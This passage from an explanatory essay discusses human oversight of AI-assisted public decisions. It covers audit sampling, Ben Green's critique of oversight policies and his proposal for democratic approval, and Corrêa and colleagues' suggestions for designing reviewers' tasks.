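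Audits take much less work than a second review of every decision. Suppose an office makes 20,000 decisions a year with the help of AI and 5% are wrong. Auditors who re-examined a random 400 would expect to find about 20 mistakes, and could estimate the error rate at somewhere between 3% and 7%, with a fiftieth of the work. But the audit would directly help only those 20 people, and the other 980 would have to rely on appeals or on changes the office made after reading the results. Relying on these is acceptable when the office can reverse the mistake with a back payment, but much less so when the mistake leads to a deportation.

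In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He also warned that human oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the overseer. Requiring two people could make this worse, because a decision that two officials have approved looks even safer.

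Green would require a public agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then have a chance to review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For a face recognition system, this would mean testing whether two reviewers stop more false matches than one before relying on them.

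Green's proposal also has difficulties. An agency that wants a system has a reason to design a test that favours it, and a majority may approve surveillance that mainly affects a minority. Approval also comes before the system is in use, when nobody knows how tired or rushed its overseers will be. Green writes about governments, so a stadium or a supermarket would need a different body to judge its evidence.

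Corrêa and colleagues draw on Green's criticism but still consider human oversight crucial to governing AI. They suggest that deployers test the overseers' tasks in advance, allow enough time for them, and have overseers form their own view before seeing the AI's output. Forming a view first works for an exam or a benefits claim, which an official can assess without help. It is harder in a face search, because the reviewer has no one to compare until the software proposes a candidate. The provider can also prevent it in any system by designing a screen that shows the AI's output first, so Corrêa and colleagues want providers and deployers to agree on the arrangements before the system is used.
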